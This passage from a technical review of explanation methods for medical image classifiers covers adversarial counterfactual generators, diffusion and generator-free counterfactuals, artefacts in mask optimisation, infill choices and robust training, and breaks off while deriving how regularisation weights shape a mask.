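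$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert x-x_s\rVert_{1,2} + \lVert x-x_a\rVert_{1,2} + \lVert x_s-x_a\rVert_{1,2}\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{BCE}(c(x),\,f(x_s)) + \text{BCE}(1-c(x),\,f(x_a))\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = \lVert \theta_s-\theta_a\rVert_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[TV(x_s-x_a)\big]$$

The similarity loss keeps all three images close together. It measures distance with both absolute (L1) and squared (L2) pixel differences, which worked better than either alone.

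The classification loss uses *c*(*x*), which is 1 if the classifier's answer for the original image is yes and 0 if it is no. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is −log *p* when the target is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when it is 0. For the patient with a score of 0.91, an adversarial image that still scores 0.91 adds 2.41 to the loss, and one that scores 0.05 adds 0.05. A similar image that scores 0.91 adds 0.09.

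In the generator-distance loss, θₛ and θₐ are the parameters of the two networks. Networks with similar parameters will probably make similar copying errors, although this is not guaranteed. The total-variation loss applies the same smoothing penalty used for masks to the difference map.

Charachon and colleagues also tried building the similarity into the networks. Their "Duo" design uses separate generators, while the generators in their "Single" design share one network except for the last one or two layers, so any detail lost in the shared part is missing from both images.

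The survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes the method as based on a generative adversarial network (GAN). This is misleading because the objective contains no discriminator (the network that tells generated images from real ones). The method requires an adversarial image to stay close to a real X-ray but does not otherwise check that it looks like one.

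### The chest X-ray experiment

Charachon and colleagues used data from a public pneumonia-detection challenge with 26,684 X-rays. They kept only the 8,851 healthy cases and the 6,012 with pneumonia, 14,863 in total, so the classifier did not have to distinguish pneumonia from other diseases. They trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, on 11,917 of these X-rays and used 1,495 for validation and 1,451 for testing. Its AUC on the test set was 0.974, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is random guessing.

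For each pneumonia case, the challenge supplies boxes that people drew around the opacities. The boxes cover 7.3% of the image on average. To compare methods fairly, Charachon and colleagues kept the strongest 10% of pixels in every map (those above the 90th percentile) and calculated their overlap score (IoU) with the boxes.

They also tried averaging the explanations of ten randomly shifted, rotated, zoomed or flipped copies of an X-ray. They explained each copy, moved the ten maps back into the original position and took the mean. Copying errors should vary between copies, while the evidence should stay in the same place.

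| Method | IoU, one pass | IoU, averaged over ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Naive difference | 0.158 | 0.208 |
| Gradient map | 0.187 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.195 | 0.244 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.204 | not tested |
| Trained mask generator | 0.208 | 0.259 |
| Two generators | **0.232** | **0.272** |

Two generators clearly beat one. However, averaging improved every method it was applied to, and it improved the naive difference by 0.050, more than it improved the two-generator map. Part of that gain may have little to do with copying errors, because averaging ten maps produces a smoother map, which can fit a box better.

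The lead also depends on the threshold. When both methods use averaging and keep the strongest 5% of pixels, the trained mask generator scores higher, at 0.221 to 0.206. A hospital that displays small regions would have reason to prefer the mask generator, at least on this measure. The two-generator method takes 0.05 seconds per image in one pass and 0.63 seconds with averaging, compared with 17 seconds for Fong and Vedaldi's search on the same hardware.

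Adding a second generator alone helped very little. Two separate generators with the smoothing loss reached an IoU of 0.164, barely above the naive 0.158, and sharing one network without the generator-distance loss gave 0.166. Sharing a network and adding the generator-distance loss raised the IoU to 0.220, but another weight also changed from 0 to 0.2, so the gain may not all come from that loss. A version with two separate final layers and different weights reached 0.232, and removing only the smoothing loss from this version lowered the IoU to 0.229. These results fit the diagnosis of reconstruction error, because the map improved when the two generators were trained to make similar errors.

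### How the loss weights were chosen

The objective has seven weights. In the version with the highest overlap, they range from 0.001 to 3, with 0.2 each for the generator distance and the smoothing. Charachon and colleagues write that they found the weights by trial and error and kept those with "the best results". They don't say which measure they used to judge the results, or whether they used the validation or test X-rays.

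Both omissions matter. If Charachon and colleagues compared weights on the test X-rays, the reported overlap is probably too high for new patients. If they chose the weights by overlap with the boxes, they selected the method for its agreement with human readers, and that agreement is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the areas the readers marked. The competing methods had some of the same advantage, since the mask sizes reported for them are also those at which they did best. But the final lead over the averaged mask generator is 0.013, with no margin of error in the tables, and tuning alone could account for a gap of that size.

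### What the overlap says about the classifier

The adversarial images are very close to the originals. In the version with the best overlap, the peak signal-to-noise ratio between them is 42.6 decibels, which for brightness values from 0 to 1 means a typical difference of about 0.7% of the full range. Darkening an opacity of average size by a fifth of the range would give a ratio of only about 25 decibels. So the generator can hardly have cleared the opacities, but it reversed nearly all of the classifier's answers (0.952 on a scale where 1 would mean all of them). A radiologist would still see the pneumonia in such an image. These are therefore adversarial examples by the usual definition, and the map shows where a faint pattern has the most effect on the classifier.

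The overlap shows that the pattern tends to lie on or near the opacities, which would be surprising if the classifier ignored them. But in a later comparison, in which the method had the same one-pass overlap of 0.232, 58.4% of the marked area lay outside the boxes. As with the brain tumour heatmaps, we cannot tell from the boxes whether the classifier or the map is responsible. X-rays that the classifier calls healthy usually have no box to compare with.

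Charachon, Cournède and colleagues made that later comparison in *Visual Explanation by Unifying Adversarial Generation and Feature Importance Attributions*, and it is unfavourable to their own earlier method. They write that good localisation does not show whether a map ranks regions by their importance to the classifier. For example, bone is bright on a CT scan, so dimming it produces a large difference even if it has little influence on the classifier.

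To measure importance, they replaced parts of each image in the order given by the map, once from most to least important and once in reverse. They combined the effects on the classifier into a single relevance score. The table gives these scores for X-rays that the classifier labelled as pneumonia, next to the overlap with the boxes.

| Method | IoU at the 90th percentile | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
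| Random order | – | 0.049 |
| Two generators (2020) | 0.232 | 0.084 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.204 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.195 | 0.363 |
| Trained mask generator | 0.208 | 0.368 |

The method with the best overlap in this group was barely better than a random order at finding what influenced the classifier. This result is evidence against treating overlap as a sign of faithfulness.

It is too early to dismiss the method, though. On X-rays labelled healthy, it scored 0.504, compared with 0.172 for a random order. On brain scans labelled as containing a tumour, it scored 0.783, compared with 0.715 for Grad-CAM. The relevance score also depends on what fills the replaced parts of the image. Charachon and colleagues used the output of a separately trained generator, because zeros and noise made every explanation method fail the test. A different generator might have given a different ranking.

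### Making the adversarial image realistic

In *Leveraging Conditional Generative Models in a General Explanation Framework of Classifier Decisions*, the same group (Charachon, Cournède and colleagues, 2021) point out that nothing in the 2020 objective requires the adversarial image to resemble a real one. They add that the pixel-by-pixel distance to the original restricts the generator so tightly that it tends to produce adversarial artefacts. Clearing an opacity changes many pixels by a large amount and so incurs a heavy penalty, while a faint pattern that fools the classifier incurs almost none.

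Their new version adds discriminators, which makes it a true GAN. One generator turns X-rays that the classifier labels as pneumonia into X-rays that it should label healthy, and another does the reverse. For each class, a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real X-rays that the classifier puts in that class, and the generators learn to produce images that the discriminators classify as real.

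They also cancelled the copying error in another way, with a variant called SyCE. The generator that turned the pneumonia X-ray into a healthy one processes its own output again and must reproduce the original X-ray. The explanation is the difference between the image after one pass and the image after two. Both images come from the same network, so they share many of its errors. A simpler variant, CyCE, compares the generated image with the original X-ray. This leaves some copying error in exchange for adversarial images that belong more convincingly to the other class.

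In the later comparison, SyCE had an overlap with the boxes of 0.299 and a relevance score of 0.298 on the pneumonia X-rays. CyCE's overlap was 0.221, slightly worse than the 2020 method's, but its relevance score was 0.357, more than four times the 2020 method's.

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) trains a GAN to make plausible counterfactual images for tuberculosis and brain tumours, then still measures the plain difference between the original and the counterfactual. However plausible the counterfactual, that difference can include the same reconstruction error as in 2020. A discriminator doesn't fully protect against artefacts either. *Visual Attribution using Adversarial Latent Transformations* warns that adversarially trained image translation can give misleading solutions when it works on pixel values, and proposes changing the network's compressed (latent) description of the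 image instead.

### Diffusion models

Much of the recent work has moved from GANs to diffusion models. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) credits DiME as the first method to use diffusion models for counterfactuals. As the diffusion model removes noise to produce a realistic image, DiME uses the classifier's gradient to push the image towards the other label. *MedDiME* (September 2026), a method for medical images, does this entirely in a compressed latent space.

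Guiding image generation with the classifier has a clear advantage over using a generator trained on the class labels. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) argues that class information should ideally come only from the classifier, and that a GAN conditioned on labels may introduce a bias. A generator that has learned from labels what pneumonia looks like can draw textbook pneumonia even when the classifier relies on side markers. That image would change the classifier's output only if both models happened to have learned the same features, and even then it would show what the generator had learned.

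*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general image model to predict how the same patient's X-ray would have looked under other circumstances. The adapted model, RadCF, uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a path from noise to an image. A person chooses what to change, RadCF generates the altered X-ray, and only then is the classifier run on it. If the score moves when the change is medically irrelevant, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut. Xing and colleagues report that RadCF's images could detect shortcut learning in a classifier and help to reduce it. This is a cleaner experiment than searching for any change that flips the label, but it can only find shortcuts that somebody thought to test.

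### What a generator cannot show, and what it adds

A generator can draw only what it has learned, so its explanations cannot show anything else the classifier uses. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) notes, for classifiers in general, that developers may train the explainer on any dataset, and that the explanation will then reveal the aspects of that dataset that are relevant to the classifier.

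Laser treatment for diabetic eye disease leaves scars on the retina, so a classifier that detects the disease in retinal photographs could learn to treat scars as a sign of it. If the generator was trained only on untreated eyes, it might produce a "healthy" version of a treated eye by removing small bleeds while leaving the scars in place or smudging them into something that resembles its training images. If the classifier's score then drops, the ophthalmologist sees a sensible explanation based on bleeds and has no hint that the scars also affect the score. Rare findings and unfamiliar cameras cause similar problems. Medical datasets are often small, and Xing and colleagues name scarce annotation and shifts between datasets among the obstacles to using counterfactual images in healthcare.

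The generator can also make the opposite error and change something that the classifier ignores. Diseased and healthy images differ in many ways, and training a generator to produce convincing images of the other class encourages it to reproduce all of those differences. For example, people with diabetes are more likely to have cataracts, which make a photograph of the retina hazy. A generator that turns healthy eyes into diseased ones may therefore add a little haze as well as bleeds. The difference map then shows both, even if the classifier responds only to the bleeds.

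*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) describes this kind of confusion in everyday photographs. Cars and bicycles often appear together, so many explanation methods wrongly give "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle". Changing one thing at a time can test for this. If adding only the haze to the original photograph does not change the score, the haze is not part of the explanation for that patient.

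Penalising large changes reduces these extra alterations, but it also makes the generator more likely to change the classifier's output through faint, artificial patterns again. With weaker penalties, the generator tends to alter the patient's appearance more broadly. Which problem a given product has depends largely on its loss weights.

### Counterfactuals without a generator

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026), Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object to using a generator to explain a classifier, because this uses one black box to explain another. They argue that when a generated image flips the label, it is difficult to tell whether the image reflects the classifier, the generator's tendencies or an accident of the optimisation. Their method instead takes pixel values from real images that the classifier has already labelled as diseased,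 so it needs no generator.

Explanations made from adversarially generated images depend on an exact definition of the evidence in those images. Let *S* be a set of pixels in an image *x*. The set is a sufficient explanation if the classifier gives the same label when every pixel outside *S* is set to a fixed baseline, typically 0, and no smaller part of *S* has this property. A complete explanation must also be necessary, so the label must change when the pixels in *S* are set to the baseline and the rest of the image is unchanged. These definitions replace the weighted penalty in the preservation and deletion objectives with a strict condition on the label.

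A tool called ReX finds sets of pixels that are enough for the classifier to give the same label as it gives the full image. It divides the image into four parts, blanks out every combination of them, and checks which of the resulting images keep the label. It then subdivides the parts that matter and repeats the process from many random starting divisions. Pixels that are often visible in the images that keep the label get a high rank, and ReX adds pixels in order of rank until the classifier gives the original label.

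Suppose the classifier labels a slice of a brain scan as free of tumour, and a clinician wants to know what would have changed its answer. The method proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the most similar slice among those that the classifier labels as containing a tumour.
2. It looks up the stored explanation for that slice and lists the distinct brightness values of the pixels in it.
3. It places a small rectangle on the patient's slice, at the centre of the other slice's explanation or wherever the clinician chooses.
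4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list and queries the classifier. If the label holds, it takes a larger step, and later tries a larger rectangle.
5. When the label changes, it smooths the outline and returns the image. If the image would have to move too far from the original, it returns nothing.

In adversarial training, an optimiser adjusts a network on thousands of images, the network can alter any pixel, and the loss weights determine which kind of alteration is favoured. The method of Kelly and colleagues involves no training, changes only one region, and uses only values that occur in a real image. Their software needs the classifier's outputs but not its gradients. Kelly and colleagues call the procedure deterministic, which is true of the steps above once the explanations are stored, but ReX uses random divisions to compute those explanations.

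Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain slices and 277 skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not. They compared it with a GAN and a diffusion model, and counted a counterfactual as successful only if it changed the label and stayed within a given distance of the original. With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain slices and 67% of the skin lesions at fairly small distances, and outperformed both other models there. The GAN also changed most brain labels, but its images differed greatly from the originals and closely resembled each other, which Kelly and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned to apply the same transformation to every image.

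The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it searches for the closest image that changes the label and the test rewards closeness. The competing methods ran with their default settings on small datasets, which tends to hurt generators. When the test allowed larger changes to the skin images, the GAN and the diffusion model succeeded more often, as did simply pasting in the explanation from the most similar diseased image.

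The classifier's weaknesses also remain after the generator is removed. The method copies brightness values but not their arrangement, so a patch with the brightness of a tumour but none of its structure may flip the label. Kelly and colleagues consider this a strength because they want an auditor to discover that a small, medically meaningless change can produce the answer "tumour". They state that clinical plausibility is not a requirement, so a clinician who took the patch for a picture of early disease would be misreading it.

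This method also has settings to inspect. The stored explanations depend on the baseline value, just as a mask depends on its infill, and a black background may suit a brain scan better than a skin photograph. The reference images limit which changes the method can try. The published algorithm smooths the image after its last query to the classifier, so anyone who displays the smoothed image should run it through the classifier again. Kelly and colleagues leave the question of whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

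## When the optimiser exploits the classifier's weaknesses

The classification term rewards any change that lowers the score. Covering the opacity in the pneumonia patient's lung is one such change, but a faint pattern spread over the whole X-ray may work just as well while leaving the opacity in place. Such a pattern is an adversarial artefact, which changes the score without removing or adding real evidence. A clinician who sees the finished mask will nevertheless assume that it marks evidence.

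### Why a mask search can turn into an attack

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) compares the mask objective with the objective for an adversarial example. An attacker looks for a small change δ to the image *x* that lowers the score *f*:

$$\min_\delta\; f(x+\delta) + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

A deletion mask with a constant infill μ also adds a change to the image. At pixel *u*, this change is

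$$\delta(u) = \big(1-m(u)\big)\big(\mu - x(u)\big)$$

The mask search is therefore an attack with one restriction, which is that each pixel can move towards μ but not away from it.

The optimiser can still change the score a lot under this restriction. Suppose that moving any pixel of a 224 by 224 X-ray by 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, shifts the log-odds of pneumonia up or down by 0.0002. For about half of the 50,176 pixels, a move towards the infill lowers the log-odds, and moving all of these pixels lowers the log-odds by about 5. The score drops from 0.91 to 0.06, although a radiologist would hardly notice the change in the image. The sparsity penalty does little to prevent this. If a pixel differs from the infill by 0.2, a mask value of 0.95 moves it by 0.01, and the penalty counts it as only a twentieth of a removed pixel.

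With a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, the 64 pixels in each block have to change together. If the pixels' effects on the score have unrelated signs, those effects largely cancel, and the same faint changes lower the score only to about 0.86. This is why artefacts are a bigger problem at high resolution, as *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports.

A mask can also lower the score by cutting through the evidence without covering it. The Oregon State University group behind that paper reported in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) that its own method, I-GOS, avoided adversarial masks at higher resolutions. Two years later, the group wrote that I-GOS tends to find masks that "break" the features a classifier uses but do not cover them entirely. On a mammogram, such a mask might make a few thin cuts across the outline of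 a mass. The score would fall, but showing the classifier only the marked pixels would not restore it.

Artefacts in an explanation can show that a faint pattern turns "pneumonia" into "healthy", which a hospital worried about tampering would want to know. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts are informative in this sense, but they want to know how the classifier behaves under normal operating conditions, and ordinary photographs almost never contain these patterns. A clinician who asks why a patient scored 0.91 also needs an explanation of normal behaviour, since a pattern that was not in the patient's X-ray cannot be the reason for the score.

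### A cup and a maypole

Fong and Vedaldi published two masks with artefacts as a warning. In the first example, GoogLeNet gave the original image an espresso score of 0.9964. The optimiser used constant, noise and blur infills together, and tried to suppress the five highest-scoring classes. The resulting mask added swirls along the rim of the cup, and the espresso score fell to 0.0000. Both penalties were weak, at a tenth of their default values (λ₁ = 10⁻⁵ and λ₂ = 10⁻³). But the learning rate was ten times the default, so the weak penalties may not be the only cause of the swirls.

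The second photograph shows a maypole, which GoogLeNet recognised with a score of 0.9568. The score again fell to 0.0000, but the mask left the pole in place and put sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky. λ₁ and λ₂ had their default values of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², so the default weights alone did not prevent the problem. The infill was a constant instead of the default blur, and Fong and Vedaldi explain that constant and noise infills create sharp contrasts more easily. Blur does not fully prevent the problem either, since it was one of the three infills used for the cup.

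The two examples prove that such masks occur but don't show how often. A score of zero after masking is also poor evidence that a mask can be trusted, because both artefacts produced that score.

### Infill unlike the training data

Masking can mislead even without an optimiser. If a radiologist draws a box on an X-ray by hand and software fills it with grey, the classifier receives an image unlike any in its training data. Jethani and colleagues point out that we then have no reason to expect any particular output. The score may fall because the box covered evidence, or only because the classifier responds unpredictably to grey boxes.

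*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* warns that the edges of black or grey infill are salient features for a classifier. On a mammogram, a round grey patch might look like a well-defined mass, so a mask meant to remove evidence could give the classifier new evidence instead.

The Oregon State group recommend a very strong blur, which avoids such borders, and they check that the fully blurred image scores close to zero. In some earlier work the score was higher, so the blurred image still contained too much of the original evidence. This check matters for pneumonia because a fully blurred chest X-ray looks hazy all over, and a classifier that associates haze with pneumonia might give it a high score.

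### Masks whose shape encodes the diagnosis

When a mask network and a classifier train together, the mask can come to encode the diagnosis. Jethani and colleagues demonstrate this with L2X, an existing method that trains the two together. When L2X kept only one pixel of each image of a handwritten digit, the classifier still identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The pixel's position can encode the digit, even though a single pixel shows too little of the image to distinguish between ten digits.

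The training objective itself can favour this behaviour. Jethani and colleagues prove that, if the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution keeps at most one pixel. The proof assumes a penalty that grows with the number of pixels kept. L2X sets a fixed limit on that number instead, but it can also encode the answer when developers choose the smallest limit that keeps the classifier accurate.

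EVAL-X is a separate classifier designed to detect such codes. It is trained on images with random masks that keep each pixel with a probability of one half. A random mask contains no information about the label, so EVAL-X can't learn a code. On the pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X's accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

They repeated the test on 5,600 chest X-rays from the NIH, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. An ordinary classifier scored 78.0% on the full X-rays, and L2X's own classifier scored 75.0% on the masked ones. EVAL-X scored only 54.0% on the same masked X-rays. An auditor who looked only at the 75.0% would have concluded that the masks kept nearly all the evidence.

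EVAL-X's poor result may partly come from its unfamiliarity with single-pixel images. The random masks used in training keep about 392 of a digit's 784 pixels, so EVAL-X would practically never have seen an image with only one. However, Jethani and colleagues compared it with classifiers trained separately for each subset of the input and got similar results.

The proposed remedy, REAL-X, trains its classifier on randomly masked images and uses that classifier to train the mask network. On the digits, its own classifier reached 93.8% accuracy and EVAL-X reached 86.7%, so most of the information was in the pixels themselves. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the kept regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X came first, with an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last, at 3.57.

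Joint training can also produce explanations that leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. The heart looks larger on an X-ray taken from front to back than on one taken from back to front, so a classifier might use the printed view label to decide what heart size is normal. A mask network that receives the whole X-ray could use the label to choose a region, then leave the label out of the mask. In artificial data with such a feature, the jointly trained methods kept it in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always kept it. However, up to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE, one of the jointly trained methods.

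If developers finish training the classifier before they train the mask network, the classifier can't learn such a code. It may still respond unpredictably to masked images, because it was trained only on complete ones.

### Restricting the mask

The earliest remedies limit the patterns that a mask can form. Fong and Vedaldi use random shifts and a coarse, smooth mask. Smoothness suppresses visible artefacts. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) compared masks for 500 everyday photographs and found that very smooth masks added almost no new edges, while unsmoothed masks added a great many.

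Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to produce clear maps for very small objects, and they attribute this to the sparsity and total-variation penalties. This loss of detail is a serious drawback for retinal photographs, where the early signs of diabetic disease may cover only a few pixels.

Later methods try to keep fine detail without the artefacts. *iGOS++* (2020) objects that earlier methods measured influence only by removing evidence, and it adds the opposite requirement. The marked region must also restore the score when everything else is replaced, which a mask that merely cuts through a feature can't do. It also changes the total-variation penalty to

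$$\sum_u e^{-\nabla x(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta$$

The new factor depends on ∇*x*(*u*), the difference in brightness between neighbouring image pixels. In a uniform area the factor is 1 and the usual penalty applies. At a strong edge it is close to 0, so the mask can change there with almost no penalty. The mask therefore tends to follow the outlines of objects instead of breaking up inside them.

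The image score recovers faster with iGOS++ masks than with I-GOS masks. When pixels return in the order given by the mask, the average score during this process is 72% for iGOS++ and 59% for I-GOS, whether the mask has 28 by 28 or 224 by 224 values. But iGOS++ optimises this measure directly, so some improvement is unsurprising. Its masks also exposed the printed-character shortcut in the COVID-19 classifier, which is better evidence for the method.

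An edge-following penalty may suit X-rays less well than photographs. Hazy opacities often have no clear edge, so the mask might stop at the nearest rib instead. The penalty also depends on a setting, σ, which *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) sets to 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.02 between neighbouring pixels then removes 98% of the penalty, and grain in an X-ray could produce such differences almost everywhere. σ is one of twelve settings the paper lists for iGOS++, while Grad-CAM has none.

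Kolek and colleagues abandon smoothness altogether. Their method, ShearletX, first rewrites the image as a sum of shearlets, which are small elongated patterns with different positions, sizes and directions. The mask then turns individual shearlets up or down instead of pixels. With *S* for the conversion into shearlets and η for random noise, the objective is

$$\max_m\; \mathbb{E}_\eta\Big[f\big(S^{-1}(m\odot Sx + (1-m)\odot\eta)\big)\Big] - \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 - \lambda_2\lVert S^{-1}(m\odot Sx)\rVert_1$$

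This is a preservation objective. The first penalty limits how many shearlets the mask keeps, and the second limits how much of the picture remains visible.

The reason for using shearlets is a theorem about edges. At an edge, the contribution of ever finer shearlets shrinks slowly, while in a smooth area it shrinks quickly. Multiplying the contributions by mask values can't make them shrink more slowly, so the mask can't create an edge where the original had none. A simpler variant, WaveletX, uses wavelets, which represent edges less efficiently, and has a similar guarantee. The theorems apply to idealised images of unlimited resolution, so Kolek and colleagues also measured artefacts on real ones with a hallucination score:

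$$\text{HS} = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image}}{\text{edge pixels in the image}}$$

If an image has 1,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 30 new ones, the score is 0.03. On average, ShearletX scored slightly worse than the very smooth masks but far better than pixel masks without smoothing, one of which had produced an artificial barn.

The hallucination score detects edges that a mask adds, such as the outline of a barn that isn't in the original image, but it can miss other artefacts. It doesn't detect a mask that only weakens existing edges, and the faint pattern in the pneumonia example might be too weak for an edge detector. ShearletX is also about five times slower than smooth pixel masks, and its output takes practice to read. It shows a partial image of edges, textures and smooth areas, sometimes in the wrong colours, and a clinician might mistake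 the missing tissue for a finding.

### Blocking invented evidence

Instead of restricting the mask, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, restrict what the altered image can activate inside the classifier. A unit in a neural network responds to a particular feature at a particular place, such as an edge or part of an object. They require that

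$$0 \le h_i(e) \le h_i(x)$$

where *hᵢ*(*x*) is the response of unit *i* to the original image and *hᵢ*(*e*) its response to the altered one. (For units with negative responses, the signs are reversed.) The altered image can therefore weaken a feature but not introduce one. In practice, the software drops the parts of the gradient that pass through units outside these limits. The classifier's own calculations stay the same, and there is no new setting to tune.

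They told the optimiser to find evidence in each of 1,000 everyday photographs for a class that was not in the picture, which should be impossible. They usually chose the class that the classifier considered least likely. Without the filter, the optimiser succeeded for every photograph on all four classifiers. For example, it turned a photograph of a lizard into an image that one classifier labelled a limousine with a score of 1. With the filter, it succeeded for 0.2% of the photographs on one classifier and none on the other three. An auditor could run a similar test by requesting an explanation for a diagnosis that the patient clearly doesn't have.

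This strongly suggests that the filter stops the optimiser from creating evidence that isn't in the image. We can conclude less about deletion masks, because the rule allows the optimiser to weaken any feature by any amount, so a mask that cuts through the outline of a mass would satisfy it. Wagner and colleagues report that the score falls faster with their deletion masks than with those of other methods, but adversarial masks also do very well on that measure.

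The extra detail can be useful in medicine. On 89 retinal photographs, the masks detected small red dots in 88.4% of the images that contained them, where a detection required at least 25% of the areas to overlap. With a stricter threshold of 50%, the figure was 86.0%, compared with 50% for an earlier method based on coarse maps. This is evidence that the masks are plausible, because they were compared with experts' markings. The filter needs access to every layer of the classifier, which the maker of a sealed product may not grant.

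### Filling mammograms with healthy tissue

Major and colleagues argue that blur and noise are unsuitable for medical images because they can introduce implausible tissue or even signs of disease. They trained their infill network to repair healthy mammograms, using 2,000 images in which they had cut up to 400 small holes at random positions.

As a control, filling random holes in healthy tissue lowered the AUC only from 0.89 to 0.88, so the filling itself seems to do little harm. Filling masses lowered the AUC to 0.83, which suggests that it removes some of the evidence.

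Even so, 0.83 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the masses painted over, the classifier still ranked most of these scans above the healthy ones. The filling may leave traces of the mass, or the classifier may rely on something else, such as the surrounding tissue. We can't tell which from the three numbers. The control is also easier than the real task, because its holes were random, while an optimiser selects holes because they change the score.

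The penalties were still needed with realistic infill. When Major and colleagues switched off the smoothing and size terms, the masks became scattered and noisy. The average distance between the centres of the marked regions and those of the annotated masses rose from 137 to 163 pixels, on scans 576 pixels high. They compared their masks only with a gradient map and with CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, because they considered blur and noise unsuitable for mammograms. The experiment therefore did not test whether infilling with healthy tissue produces better masks than blurring does.

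Kolek and colleagues deliberately avoid realistic infill because a good infill network may redraw what the mask removed. If a preservation mask keeps half of an enlarged heart, a network trained on all kinds of chest X-rays might complete the other half at the same size. The score would stay high and the missing half would look unimportant. Training the network only on healthy scans, as Major and colleagues did, reduces this risk, but the hospital then needs enough healthy scans from its own type of equipment.

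### Training a classifier that is harder to fool

The remaining option is to repair the classifier. In adversarial training, developers make the small change to each training image that most alters the classifier's output, and penalise the classifier for that alteration. In *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues trained one classifier this way and another the ordinary way, then averaged their probabilities to make a third.

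| Classifier | Accuracy, main test set | Accuracy, second dataset | Answers unchanged by an attack | Overlap with lesions (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 89.5% | 15.2% | 0.09 |
| Robust | 78.4% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 0.15 |
| Average of both | 89.7% | 87.9% | 19.4% | 0.15 |

The overlap comes from a type of gradient map on 41 retinal photographs. For counterfactual images, which the optimiser made by changing pixels directly, the overlap rose from 0.07 to 0.13. The changes for the ordinary classifier were only vaguely related to diseased areas, while those for the other two classifiers were more realistic. Oddities remained, such as artificial blood vessels drawn over lesions to make an eye look healthy.

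The robust classifier alone is hard to justify in a clinic because it loses 11 percentage points of accuracy on the main test set and 23 on the second dataset. The average is about as accurate as the ordinary classifier, and its explanations are as good as the robust one's, but an attack still changes about four in five of its answers. A search for the smallest change could therefore still end in an artefact.

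To two decimal places, the average has the same accuracy as its ordinary half and the same lesion overlap as its robust half. Its explanations may therefore mainly reflect the robust half, which is less accurate. Boreiko and colleagues take the better overlap as a sign of better explanations, but overlap measures plausibility and can't show which half the explanations reflect. The average is also a new classifier, so a hospital can't use its explanations to explain a different product it already uses.

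### Signs of an artefact

Some artefacts are visible in the mask. Swirls, fringes and scattered dots are suspicious, especially where they trace an edge without covering anything, as on the rim of the cup. Marks on an empty part of the image are also suspicious, such as the sky behind the maypole or the black area around the patient on a chest X-ray. A mark in that black area could be a correct explanation if it covers a side marker, so the reader should check whether anything is underneath it.

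The masked image is often more informative than the mask. If the score has collapsed but a radiologist can still see the opacity clearly, the mask has probably exploited a weakness in the classifier. It may also have done so if removing the marked region makes the score collapse but the region alone can't restore it, although the classifier may instead need the opacity together with its surroundings.

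A strange mask may also mean that the explanation method is working but somebody has tampered with the image. Fong and Vedaldi computed masks for ordinary photographs and for photographs altered by an attack, and the masks for the altered photographs looked abnormal. A classifier trained on the masks alone told the two groups apart with 93.6% accuracy.

Finally, the masked image can score higher than the original. Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box over the back bumper of a pickup truck, which another explanation method had highlighted, and the score for "pickup" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen from their own mask lowered it to 0.018. The bumper may have been lowering the score, or the blur may have added something that raised it. Repeating the test with other infills helps to show which, because a rise that occurs with only one infill probably comes from that infill.

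A preservation mask that raises the classifier's score hasn't necessarily isolated the disease, though a vendor might present the increase as proof that it has. Suppose the full X-ray scores 0.91 and the marked patch alone scores 0.99. The preservation objective rewards every increase in the score, even above the original value, so the optimiser can gain by adding evidence through the shape and edges of the mask. The 0.99 may also be genuine, if the rest of the X-ray contained signs of health. A clinician can't tell from the score alone which explanation is correct.

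## How the regularisation weights change the mask

Penalties on size and roughness keep many artefacts out of a mask, but they can also exclude real evidence. A developer who raises a regularisation weight to remove speckles may also lose small lesions, or a shortcut that an auditor needed to see. For a simplified classifier, a short calculation shows exactly when this happens.

### When marking a region pays off

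Take a deletion mask with only the values 0 and 1, and call a pixel marked if the mask deletes it. The objective is then

$$\lambda_1 A + \lambda_2 E + f$$

Here *A* is the number of marked pixels, and *f* is the classifier score that remains. *E* is the edge length, the number of places where a marked pixel borders an unmarked one. β makes no difference for full jumps like these.

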